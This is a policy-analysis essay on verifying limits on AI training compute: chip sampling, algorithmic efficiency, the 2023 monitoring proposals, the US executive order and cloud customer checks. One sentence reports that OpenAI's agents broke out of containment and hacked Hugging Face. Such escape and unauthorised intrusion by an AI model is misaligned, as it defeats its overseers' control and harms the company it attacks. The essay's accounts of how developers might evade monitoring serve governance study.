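The argument that prohibited training would stay large enough to detect rested on recent history. Most breakthroughs had come from larger models or more training data, both of which take more compute. Some abilities, such as working through a problem step by step, seemed to appear only in the largest models. The leading companies were spending more and more on compute, presumably because they expected to need it. Shavit conceded that a developer who wants one narrow ability can often get it with far less compute.

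Shavit also admitted several gaps. The design could miss someone who trains a small vision model for a terrorist's drone on a few gaming cards, or who fine-tunes an existing model for a harmful purpose. It also can't stop anyone from copying a finished model. A Verifier can't guarantee that it will detect runs small enough to use only the untracked chips sold before a registry existed. Shavit left out personal computers because covering them would require governments to police what individuals do on their own machines.

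### How fast the target shrinks

Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into one capability score per model, then related the scores to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b rises as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share training methods and differ mainly in size. Their average estimate of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

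Suppose a treaty bans a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a 90 percent chance of detection, Shavit's sampling formula gives:

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | H100s needed for a year at peak speed | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 3,171 | 75 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 529 | 457 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 88 | 2,750 |
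| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 | 16,500 |

Inspectors could handle this for a while. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, 2,750 inspections a year would require three inspectors. For Shavit's estimate of 10 million chips worldwide, the number of inspectors would have to grow from about 23 to 840 in two years, three times as many as the IAEA had in 2021.

The table also makes the optimistic assumption that the owner's stock of chips stays constant. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. If this owner's capacity grew at that rate, the sample after one year would be about 1,190 chips rather than 457.

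Hidden chips are a more serious problem. After two years the banned run would need only about 220 H100s, even at the speed Meta achieved in practice. That is far too few for satellites to find reliably, and a random sample of declared chips would not include hidden ones.

All of this depends on a very uncertain estimate. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, which is wide mostly because the three Llama families imply quite different values of k. The sample after one year could therefore be from 75 to about 3,800 chips. When they tracked the models with the most efficient training instead of the highest scores, their central estimate was ninefold.

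They also assumed that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, but lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little for small runs, or even make them worse, and help only as compute grows. A cheater trying to shrink a run would then gain less from each year's progress than the table suggests. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers, so it isn't clear how much it would help a Verifier.

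### Letting the limit follow the frontier

Shavit replied that inspectors may not need to keep tracking a fixed level of capability, because society most needs time to adapt to new abilities. Those are likely to come from runs near the frontier, which are the easiest to detect. The Verifier could also tighten its settings gradually as smaller runs became more capable.

The largest training runs grew exponentially up to August 2026, according to the Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, though the figures for recent models are uncertain. If the owner of 100,000 H100s attempted a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need to examine only about 14 chips a year.

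A limit that rises with the frontier stops covering capabilities it used to cover. If a model that can break into computer networks was too dangerous to train last year, it doesn't become safe just because more people can afford to train it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it drops from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in a little over two and a half years. At fiftyfold a year, that takes 14 months. A moving limit can't enforce a permanent ban, but it can give people time to prepare defences, which may be very valuable.

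The reply also assumes that the biggest runs produce the most capable models, and this turned out to be a poor guide in 2026.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training.

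Outsiders had reason to expect larger training runs. Willison (2025) quotes a note in which the writer Ethan Mollick says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

A treaty with a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would have permitted most of the 2026 models, so inspectors could have checked every chip used to train those models without finding a violation. A limit pegged to the largest known run would have been five times as high, based on the estimated size of Grok 4.

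Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about regulation. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes company co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the figure EU law already uses (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

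McCandlish also blamed reliance on the higher figure for leaving an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked the company, and California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law.

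Lowering the limit to 10^25 FLOP makes the Verifier's job harder but not hopeless. Such a run still needs at least 317 H100s for a year, or about 790 at Meta's rate. The owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 760 inspections a year instead of 75, but Shavit estimates that one inspector could do more than that in a year. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for a particular number much more than the case for sampling chips.

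Lower compute requirements would be a bigger problem for plans to keep dangerous training out of reach for many years. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

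In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov argued that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. The disclosure covers only "most" of Anthropic's models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If one of them needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods cut that to a third, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Nesov's figures are guesses, but they are consistent with the disclosure.

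Developers also need compute for more than the final training run. McCandlish called compute an important foundation for AI research, even though much recent progress came from better algorithms. A laboratory that has to discover its own methods may therefore need many more chips than it uses to train its final model, and a Verifier could count those chips. However, a developer who copies published methods can skip much of that research.

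### Training across distant sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centres at once. Splitting a training run this way doesn't weaken Shavit's sampling as long as every site uses registered AI chips and one Verifier covers them all, because the formula depends on how many chips take part, not where they are.

Splitting a run across sites makes undeclared sites harder to find. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in six months would take about 16,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 16 megawatts. If the chips were split evenly between two sites, each site would draw about 8 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect. A developer willing to wait a year would need only half the chips and could stay below that level with a single site.

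The chips are also spread well beyond a few famous laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Inspectors who visited only those five would miss most of the places where someone could train a model.

Training on gaming cards would be a more fundamental problem, since the registry wouldn't include them. The main obstacle to such training is the speed of the links between chips, which Shavit gives as 900 gigabytes a second for an H100 and 64 for a leading gaming card. Slow links are no longer a complete barrier, because developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still far from the frontier, at about a fortieth of the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

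If training on consumer chips became practical, Shavit suggested looking for the buildings that housed them instead, regulating the high-capacity switches needed to connect so many cards, or permanently attaching each card to a processor that could log its activity. Any of these would considerably expand a system designed to leave consumer hardware alone.

### Reinforcement learning and running models

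Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without another large round of pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, from Kaplan's post, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measured pre-training on different data and the index scores came from different test set-ups.

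Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its capabilities index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused it.

Reinforcement learning is difficult for a Verifier to detect because much of it looks like ordinary use. Many of the chips run the model to produce attempts at a problem, while others use the graded attempts to adjust the weights. A classifier that separates training from running a model could correctly label the first group as running a model and still miss that they are part of a training run. The chips in this group also need less communication with one another, since they mostly receive updated weights and send back their attempts. A cap on the links between groups of chips would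 therefore hinder them less than it would hinder pre-training.

Snapshots still help here because, as Shavit noted, firmware could log the weights of a model in use just as it does for a model in training. If the weights on a chip keep changing between snapshots, the Prover has to explain why. But this requires logging every chip that runs a large model, including those that serve customers.

Running a finished model for longer creates no training run to detect, and the capacity to do this is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

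Some researchers have responded by no longer trying to detect individual training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log everything its chips do, sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They count the attempts made during reinforcement learning as internal use of a model, and record whether any job's output feeds into training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of how one company allocates its compute.

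Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6 percent would be 6,000 chips. At Meta's rate, those could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year, enough for a run well above the threshold that Anthropic now recommends. An audit that accurate could show whether a company had slowed down overall, but it couldn't rule out a single prohibited model.

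### Learning from another model's outputs

A developer can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it, so its own training run can be small.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data because the compute used for the teacher model could distort the relationship between a model's capability and its final training run. Their sixfold annual decline therefore does not cover distillation, for which no comparable estimate seems to exist.

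By a rough calculation, training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of a teacher model's output takes about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in eight days at Meta's rate. The strict draft treaty of 2025 would let people keep that many chips outside monitored facilities, and its approval rules start at 10^22 FLOP. To catch the run among 100,000 H100s by random sampling, inspectors would have to examine each chip about 18 times a year. A run this small wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model, because how much of the teacher's ability the new model acquires depends on the task and the data.

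Distillation still requires someone to train the teacher model first, and inspectors have a much better chance of detecting that run than the distillation run. The teacher's owner can make distillation harder by restricting who may use the model and how much output they can collect, but loses that control if it publishes the weights.

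## Public calls to track GPUs and inspect AI developers in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few months, proposals to monitor training runs had moved from research papers and government consultations into newspapers and Senate hearings. The new advocates ranged from the head of OpenAI to people who wanted such companies to stop training large models altogether. They agreed that governments should know who was training the largest models, but not on whether governments should be able to stop a run. Few of them explained how the monitoring would work.

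### From a request for insight to a call for a shutdown

Sam Altman made the mildest request, writing in OpenAI's post *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". He did not name a scale or say whether the information would come from developers or inspectors, and he did not ask for governments to have the power to stop a run. He also suggested that developers might at some point need an independent review before training, and that the most advanced ones might agree to limit how fast their compute grew.

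A month later, the Future of Life Institute quoted that last suggestion in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), and said the time to act on it had come. The institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. For the longer term, it wanted new regulators to track highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter.

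The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Its limit, systems "more powerful than GPT-4", was also hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* suggested that a compute threshold could serve as a proxy, but gave no number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers later wrote the strict draft treaty of 2025. His TIME article of 29 March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and the closure of all large computing clusters, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He proposed a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. On monitoring, he wrote, "Track all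 GPUs sold." He said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a cluster.

A reporter raised Yudkowsky's article at a White House press briefing. Vice summarized it fairly bluntly in the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* and added that his measures would inevitably cause a wider war. Yudkowsky himself claimed that countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

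### April: chips that alert the regulator

Three weeks after its letter, the Future of Life Institute published a more practical plan, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Anyone seeking a large amount of specialised computing power for AI would first have to complete a risk assessment. Governments would monitor chip use in data centres on their territory, and chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to identify their large customers. The institute noted that the US export rules of October 2022 required licences only for certain destinations, so they would not reveal someone assembling a large cluster inside the United States.

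The institute also wanted governments to regulate the supply chain so that "chip firmware can alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs". In a footnote it cited Shavit's design, which it called "a detailed system", and in other notes it cited the British submission of 2022 on monitoring compute. This was the first call that year to offer a technical basis.

Muehlhauser's list of ideas for US policy followed on 17 April. Besides security features on chips, he proposed that the government track all chips above a certain performance level, perhaps the one in the export rules, and require licences to bring together large numbers of them and to develop the most capable models. He warned that without tracking, developers could use undeclared chips and make the other rules pointless.

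Muehlhauser suggested that each large cluster have an emergency power switch with no network connection. Most data centres had no such switch, as far as he knew, and the lack of one had worsened a fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg. Chips might also obey a remote shutdown command, though a cyberattack could interfere with it. He cautioned that none of the ideas on his list had received enough scrutiny or was ready to implement, and that any of them might do more harm than good.

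### May to October: licences, inspectors and a "kill switch"

On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing records that he proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed one, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. For international rules, he cited the IAEA as a precedent and the chip supply chain as a source of American leverage. He did not explain how the agency would detect a developer who trained without a licence.

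Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI much more capable than humans. It would inspect systems above a threshold, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how developers released and secured them. Governments might also agree to limit how much AI could improve each year, backed by the new organisation. The three made the technical case in one sentence, writing that tracking compute and energy use could go a long way towards making the idea workable.

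The comparison with the IAEA is loose, because the IAEA only inspects, while national regulators license reactors. The authority OpenAI proposed would handle both inspection and licensing for companies in every participating country.

In October 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil of the campaign group Control AI published *Taking control*, a plan aimed at the British government's coming AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* proposed banning all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, except at a single international laboratory that the signatory countries would run together. Runs between a second, lower threshold and this cap could go ahead only if the developer produced evidence that they were safe.

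Each government would also keep a register of large runs and maintain a "kill switch", a procedure in which a small team of officials would contact the developer or cloud company and order it to halt a run or withdraw a model. Every few months the officials would hold a drill, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit.

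| Date in 2023 | Call | What to track | Who would track it | Power to stop a run | Technical basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | OpenAI (Altman's post) | Training runs above some size | Major governments | None requested | None |
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute, open letter | Highly capable systems and large pools of compute | New regulators | Voluntary pause, or else a government moratorium | None |
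| 29 March | Yudkowsky | All GPUs sold | Governments, with help from intelligence agencies | Total ban on large runs, backed by military force | None |
| 12 April | Future of Life Institute, policy brief | Data centres, chips, and large customers of suppliers | National governments, suppliers and cloud companies | Refusing access to compute | Shavit's design and the 2022 British submission |
| 17 April | Muehlhauser | Advanced chips, large clusters and frontier models | US government | Refusing a licence, cutting the power, perhaps remote shutdown | A list of possible chip functions |
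| 16 May | Altman's Senate testimony | Developers above a capability or compute threshold | A US agency, with some form of global rules | Refusing or withdrawing a licence | Control of the chip supply chain |
| 22 May | OpenAI | Compute and energy use | An international authority | Limits on release, and perhaps on the yearly pace of progress | One sentence on feasibility |
| October | Miotti and Wasil | Data centres and registered runs | National governments, then an international body | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, and orders to halt | Baker's study, and Shavit's design as a later possibility |

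### Where the calls outran the research

Shavit had offered a "high-level solution design" and said it was not "shovel-ready". Its purpose was to identify open problems. If researchers could not solve them, they would have to change the design or claim less for it.

The Future of Life Institute's automatic alert to regulators would require much more than Shavit's firmware, which only keeps a log for inspectors to interpret later and cannot determine whether a run is authorised. The chips would have to detect training, combine their data with data from thousands of other chips, and alert the regulator even if their owner tried to prevent it.

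Yudkowsky cited no design, and his demands would have been hard to meet with any of those available. Shavit's registry covered only data-centre chips, whereas "all GPUs" includes the graphics cards in millions of gaming computers. The falling ceiling would have been even harder to enforce. Yudkowsky gave no starting figure, but if the ceiling began at 10^24 FLOP and fell sixfold a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate, then after three years 16 H100s running at the speed Meta achieved could exceed it in just over eight days.

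Miotti and Wasil were more cautious, writing only that monitoring "may eventually involve" methods like Shavit's. They thought that nuclear verification techniques might be enough for now because only a few data centres could support advanced AI development. But the Future of Life Institute's brief contains an estimate that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, or roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil's cap on training compute was less than a twentieth of that. It was low enough for 80 H100s to exceed in little over a year, whereas Baker had tested nuclear methods against a violation that needed 10,000 chips.

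Remote shutdown also remained an idea. Two years after Muehlhauser's list, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still described chips that work only with a valid licence as something designers could build in the future.

Several of the measures proposed in 2023 required no new technology. Governments could have registered large training runs, made cloud companies identify their customers and installed power switches with existing chips. Those measures work reasonably well on companies that obey the law. The worldwide ban that some people called for would have needed much more, because it had to work on governments that might cheat.

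### Surveillance

In July, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the main civil-liberties case against these proposals. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), he argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and might undo some of what societies had gained since the Enlightenment. He thought the balance between defending society and leaving it able to defend itself was delicate, and preferred openness and broad consultation.

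OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping the development of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They treated this as a reason to build the technology carefully.

Shavit had anticipated the worry and called policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The design also could not detect small training runs, which Shavit considered a safeguard against abuse by authoritarian governments.

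That protection lasts only as long as governments monitor just the largest runs, and the draft treaty of 2025 went far beyond them. Howard's objection is therefore fairly weak against a duty to report the few largest runs, but strong against a permanent ban. Supporters of compute governance acknowledged the danger in a 2024 summary of their case, GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which says that compute governance could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that "some things are better ungoverned".

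### Concentration of power

Howard also argued that licensing would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. This objection is more serious if advanced AI is as powerful as the advocates expected, because a law that lets only a few organisations build it would then give those organisations an enormous advantage over everyone else.

Computing power was already concentrated in a few companies. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI*, published in September 2023, treated that concentration as a problem in its own right and included antitrust action among its remedies. Requiring cloud companies to check their customers gives those companies another job and more information about potential competitors.

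Senators and witnesses also raised the issue at the May hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a new agency, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules become so burdensome that only the biggest companies can comply. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology, Altman saw "benefits and danger" and said one benefit was that regulators would have fewer developers to watch. He was probably right, and that gives regulators an uncomfortable reason to prefer an industry with few competitors.

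Altman responded to Marcus's worry by proposing that the rules apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and spare start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. OpenAI's post of 22 May likewise proposed exempting models below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. These exemptions would protect developers while they stayed small, but a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders would need the government's permission. A duty to report large training runs carries much less of this risk, because the government would learn about new competitors without having to approve them.

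Miotti and Wasil's plan is the most extreme, giving one laboratory the sole right to train above the cap. They argued that this would be more democratic than leaving such decisions to private companies. Whether it would be depends on who controls the laboratory, and they left most details of its governance to later negotiations.

### Open research

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing on practical grounds as well. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they wanted academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test leading models, which they considered a better way to find and address the risks. They feared that if only a few companies had such models, those companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

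They also reported that one recent model was trained on 384 A100 chips for 60 days. At their range of cloud prices, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would have used about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed four months later. Exceeding the cap would thus have cost roughly $3 million to $9 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

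By these numbers, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed that model but left developers of open models little room to train larger ones. It would also have been hard to enforce, because so many people could afford to break it. A threshold near the size of GPT-4 would have avoided most of both problems in 2023, but it would have permitted the models that worried Miotti and Wasil. Shavit did not want to restrict open research in general, and wrote that many types of model should be legal to train and freely available.

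### China and other countries that refuse

Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman in May that without doing something about China, "you'll never quite get this right". Altman replied that the rules did not necessarily need to come from a world organisation, as long as they had a global effect. He later said that one danger of regulation was that it could slow American companies while China moved ahead.

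Verification alone cannot deal with a country that never joins an agreement. None of the eight calls included evidence that China would agree to inspections. Muehlhauser said he had yet to see a proposal for a global agreement that seemed both feasible and effective, and thought the United States should act first and then persuade others. Miotti and Wasil proposed incentives, including shared expertise for countries that joined and restrictions on advanced chips for those that stayed out.

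Yudkowsky argued that China had to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, so he allowed no exception for armies. He proposed using force against countries that still refused. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk discuss policy, debated this at length. One called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. Others replied that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

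Much of the disagreement depended on how likely the readers thought a catastrophe was. The reader who called the bombing suicidal accepted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of disaster above 99 percent, as the reader believed Yudkowsky did, but considered it insane if the chance was below 20 percent. Better chip monitoring would not resolve this dispute, though it could make an agreement more attractive to a country that already shared some of the fear.

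### Where the advocates stand in 2026

Altman's position has changed more than once. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and joined other executives in urging a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. According to Fortune (2025), he warned that poorly designed regulation could slow American AI down.

In July 2026, however, OpenAI endorsed an open letter signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, which they said the world did not yet have. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and Jack Clark, who had helped write the British proposals of 2022, signed it.

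Yudkowsky's institute still wants much more. Its president, Nate Soares, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it understated the danger. The Future of Life Institute has also moved beyond its call for a six-month pause. Its September 2025 statement, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

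Wasil took up the question that *Taking control* had left for later, in the 2024 study of verification methods with Reed and colleagues.

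## From monitoring proposals to reporting rules: the US executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required AI developers to tell the US government about their largest training runs. The British government had so far only asked the public whether measuring compute might be useful. Section 4.2 of the American order set numerical thresholds for reporting, but it gave officials no technical means of checking that the reports were true.

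### What companies had to report

The text, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or meant to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

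- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the finished weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, such as help with biological weapons or an ability to copy itself

The order used compute as a stand-in for these abilities until Commerce set its own criteria. The duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both kinds meant that a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s could reach in about a month at the speed Meta achieved.

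Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The requirement applied to clusters housed in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second.

That speed takes about 100,000 H100s if one counts 16-bit operations, or 50,000 if one counts 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast. The order didn't specify which to count, although Brundage and colleagues had described this accounting problem in 2020. By either count, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s was well below the limit, yet it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster below the reporting limit, so officials could not rely on cluster reports to find training runs that developers had failed to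 report. A developer could also have avoided reporting a larger cluster by dividing its chips between two data centres.

Under the last part of Section 4.2, Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could aid cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to supply the same information, verify their foreign customers' identities, and keep records of payment methods, contact details and internet addresses.

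Until Commerce chose other criteria, a foreign customer's run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations a second. Six months of training on a cluster the size of Meta's would have met the first condition but not the second.

### The Defense Production Act

The duty to report training runs and clusters rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Act lets the government put defence contracts ahead of other orders, finance industries that matter for defence, and survey industry for vulnerabilities. Biden's order relied on the power to gather information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later drafted a permanent rule and presented it as an amendment to the regulations for these surveys.

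The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that much of the concern behind the order was over social harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, while Section 4.2 drew its authority from a national defence law on military supply. This criticism is weaker for Section 4.2 than for the order as a whole, because the section covers models defined by threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. However, a standing duty to report safety tests goes well beyond the usual defence survey, which covers what an industry can supply.

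The cloud rules had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. President Obama had declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President Trump used it in January 2021, on his last full day in office, to order identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden's message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, describes the new cloud provisions as additional record-keeping and reporting requirements under the same emergency.

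### What the order left out

| Measure | In the earlier proposals | In Section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A very high threshold for reporting, usually with no number | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data |
| Developers' reports | Notice of large training runs, first as a voluntary pilot | Compulsory, and covering plans, security and test results |
| Record of hardware | A registry of every AI chip | Location and speed of the very largest clusters |
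| Customer checks | All customers who use very large amounts of compute | Foreign customers only |
| Evidence from chips | Logged weight snapshots and remote attestation | None |
| Proof of what a run did | Training transcripts that a Verifier could test | None |
| Inspection | Random samples of chips | None |
| Permission to train | Licences, in some of the 2023 proposals | None |

The order doesn't explain these omissions, but limited legal authority is a likely reason. Congress had passed no law on large AI models, so the president had to rely on existing powers. A power to collect information doesn't allow an agency to forbid a training run or make Nvidia redesign its chips.

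However, legal limits do not explain the lack of inspections well. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports from a company and inspect its records and premises. Commerce could probably have sent an inspector to compare a developer's report with its computing logs, even if the inspector could not have sampled chips as Shavit proposed.

Time and technology were bigger obstacles to any requirement involving the chips. The Commerce Department had 90 days to act, and Shavit's proposed logger and transcript tests were still unsolved research problems.

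The government also needed less proof than a treaty body would. The companies it had in mind were mostly American, and seven of them had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer. A company that lied to a federal agency would risk prosecution, and its employees could expose it. Self-reporting was a reasonable start under those conditions.

### Egan and Heim's customer checks

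The most detailed plan for checking cloud customers came out in the same month as the order. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require large-scale computing providers to identify their customers, as banks do. Janet Egan was at Harvard, and Lennart Heim of GovAI had worked on the British submissions.

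Egan and Heim were partly trying to close a gap in the export controls of October 2022. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still rent one through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals, which they thought would push customers towards other countries' providers. They also saw an advantage in renting over selling. A chip is beyond American control once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

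The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a compute threshold, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider tracks each customer's total from its billing records, which already show how many chips the customer rented and for how long.
3. It issues warnings as the customer approaches the threshold, for instance at 50 and 80 percent.
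4. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it). It checks these details against government registers and asks what the computing is for.
5. The provider reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models need.
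6. If the customer reaches the threshold without passing the checks, the provider ends its access.

An H100 performs at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to about 28 million chip-hours at full speed. A customer with 10,000 H100s would trigger the first warning after 58 days and the second after 93, and would reach the threshold after 116. Assuming that chips always run at full speed overstates the real computation, but the provider never has to look at the customer's code or data.

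In practice, Egan and Heim expected providers to know much sooner, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and customers negotiate them with sales staff in advance. Most customers would be far below the threshold or clearly above it, so few companies would face the checks.

They worried more about evasion. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones, until Congress tightened the rules against it. An AI developer could do the same with compute. If the customer in the example rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each provider would count only about 7 million chip-hours in those 116 days, a quarter of the threshold, and none would issue a warning. Training would be slower, because the four groups of chips would have poor connections to one another.

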